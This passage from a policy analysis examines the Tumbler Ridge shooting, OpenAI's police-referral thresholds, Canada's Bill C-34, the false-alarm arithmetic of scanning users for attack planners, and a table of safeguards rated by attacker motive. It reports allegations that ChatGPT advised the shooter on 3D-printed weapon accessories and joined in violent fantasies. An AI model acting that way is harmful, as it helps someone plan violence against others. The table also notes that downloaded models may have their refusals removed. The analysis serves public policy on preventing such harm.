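The content of her conversations is less certain. The magazine Mother Jones published an account of them in September without disclosing its sources (The Canadian Press, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, 2026). In November, the magazine alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to provide documents for an investigation that covers these interactions. The company is contesting the order in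 court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

Her motive is unclear too. In July, police still described their investigation as "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*). An assessor should not count her as an ideological actor without better evidence. But the case is relevant to ideological actors, because a company can face the same decision about someone planning an attack for a cause.

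The case shows a weakness in requiring an attack to be imminent. Most lone actors prepare for a few weeks to a year, so a conversation that reveals a plan may take place long before the attack. This is more likely when the attacker is more patient. Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had eight months to investigate, but they might have found too little evidence to act.

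### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had begun revising its rules before the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the criteria had become more flexible for users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would now refer the account it had banned. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026. It gave no breakdown and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no earlier figure for comparison. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the referred users were dangerous or how many dangerous users the company missed. Regular safety reports, due to begin in early 2027, may help if they include outcomes.

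According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs. The company plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. These changes might interrupt someone who is still undecided, but a committed planner could look up past attacks elsewhere.

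British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to notify police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General's statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). Several victims and their families have sued as well. The province has also asked the federal government to change the criminal law to make AI companies accountable, as The Canadian Press reports in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

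The federal government introduced its own online safety bill in June. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a new regulator would write guidelines on when companies should notify the federal police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, whether or not an attack is imminent. Chatbots would also have to interrupt users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone and direct them to a crisis service with human staff. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

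As introduced, the bill would not require companies to search conversations for harmful content. Its chatbot rules would apply to publicly accessible services that communicate over the internet, so they would not cover a model running privately on an attacker's computer.

### A million false alarms

Any company that looks for attackers among its users has to deal with how rare they are. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning attacks. Software flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then escalate 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the other flagged users.

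| Stage | Planning attacks | Not planning attacks | Share planning attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 900 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 720 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 15 |

Although the software correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless. If it checked each conversation separately, it could wrongly flag far more people. With a 0.1% error rate per conversation and independent errors, someone who had 100 harmless conversations would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm, which would mean about 95 million people wrongly flagged.

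Human review is affordable at the smaller scale. At ten minutes per account, reviewing a million accounts would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 93 full-time staff. But each reviewer would see only about ten real planners a year among nearly 11,000 accounts. Reviewers would rarely learn which decisions had been right unless the police told the company what they found.

Review also intrudes on privacy, because company staff would read conversations from a million harmless people, including some about illness, sex or family problems. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

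A mistaken report can do more serious harm. Police might visit the home of a novelist, or of a teenager who wrote something violent in anger. An encounter with armed officers could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. People who hear about such visits may also stop discussing violent thoughts they want help controlling.

### Where to set the threshold

The case for reporting more people is that a missed attacker can kill. Suppose the 720 planners in the example would kill two people each, about the average for European lone-actor plots, and that reports let the police prevent a quarter of those deaths. Reporting would then save 360 lives a year, with about 28 people wrongly reported for each life saved. Some people would accept that trade. But if only 100 users were planning attacks, about 280 people would be wrongly reported for each life saved. The right threshold therefore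 depends heavily on the attempt rate, one of the least certain numbers in the assessment.

It also matters which threshold the company lowers. Suppose more sensitive software caught 95% of planners instead of 90%, but flagged 0.5% of harmless users instead of 0.1%. It would find 50 more planners and flag four million more harmless users, or 80,000 for each extra planner. This could happen under Brobst's proposal in Breaking Defense to look for suspicious accounts even when no conversation breaks the rules.

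The failure in the Tumbler Ridge case came after detection. The software had found the account, and human reviewers had judged it serious enough to ban. Reporting more of the accounts that reviewers ban would add far fewer false alarms than wider searches would, so the case much more strongly supports lowering the threshold for referrals.

Companies could still go too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, warns that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would give AI companies a strong incentive to protect themselves. Lawsuits over missed attackers create a similar incentive, since a company may pay far more for missing one killer than for making many mistaken reports.

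Reporting more people may also drive the most careful attackers to private models. If half of the 1,000 planners moved, reviewers would report 360 planners instead of 720, but still about 10,000 harmless people. Only about one report in 29 would concern a real planner.

In borderline cases, a company could keep a banned account's records for a limited time without contacting the police. If a relative or teacher later reported a concern, police with legal authority could ask for the records. This could be useful because other people often learn something about a lone actor's plans. Bill C-34 would require social media companies to keep certain violent and terrorist content for a year after removing it, but it has no such rule for chatbots.

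A reasonable policy would keep automated searches narrow, have trained staff review the results, and refer credible threats even when no date is known. The company should also publish how many referrals were mistaken. This policy would miss attackers who never confide in a monitored chatbot, so it should not replace controls on materials or ordinary police work.

### Safeguards by motive

The ratings below are judgements about a typical attacker with each motive. The last column shows what remains of each safeguard if the attacker uses a downloaded model of similar ability.

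| Safeguard | Profit-seeking | Ideological | Personal grievance | State-directed | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of prosecution | Strong if police can reach him | Weak, but may deter helpers | Weak if he expects to die | Weak if his government protects him | Unchanged |
| Added cost and delay | Strong | Moderate; strong if she runs out of money or police have time to find her | Moderate; anger may fade | Weak | Mostly lost |
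| Refusals | Moderate | Weak alone; useful as a warning to reviewers | Moderate if he acts on impulse | Weak | Lost if someone has removed them |
| Identity checks | Strong | Moderate when combined with bans | Moderate when combined with bans | Weak | Lost |
| Account bans | Moderate | Weak without identity checks | Moderate if he acts on impulse | Weak | Lost |
| Reports to police | Moderate; weak if he is abroad | Strong if she reveals her plans | Strong if he reveals his plans | Weak | Lost |
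| Restricted access to capable tools | Strong | Strong against novices, weak against approved experts | Strong against outsiders, weak against approved users | Moderate | Lost |
| Controls on materials | Weak for cybercrime | Strong for weapons that need controlled materials | Strong for weapons that need controlled materials | Weak | Unchanged |
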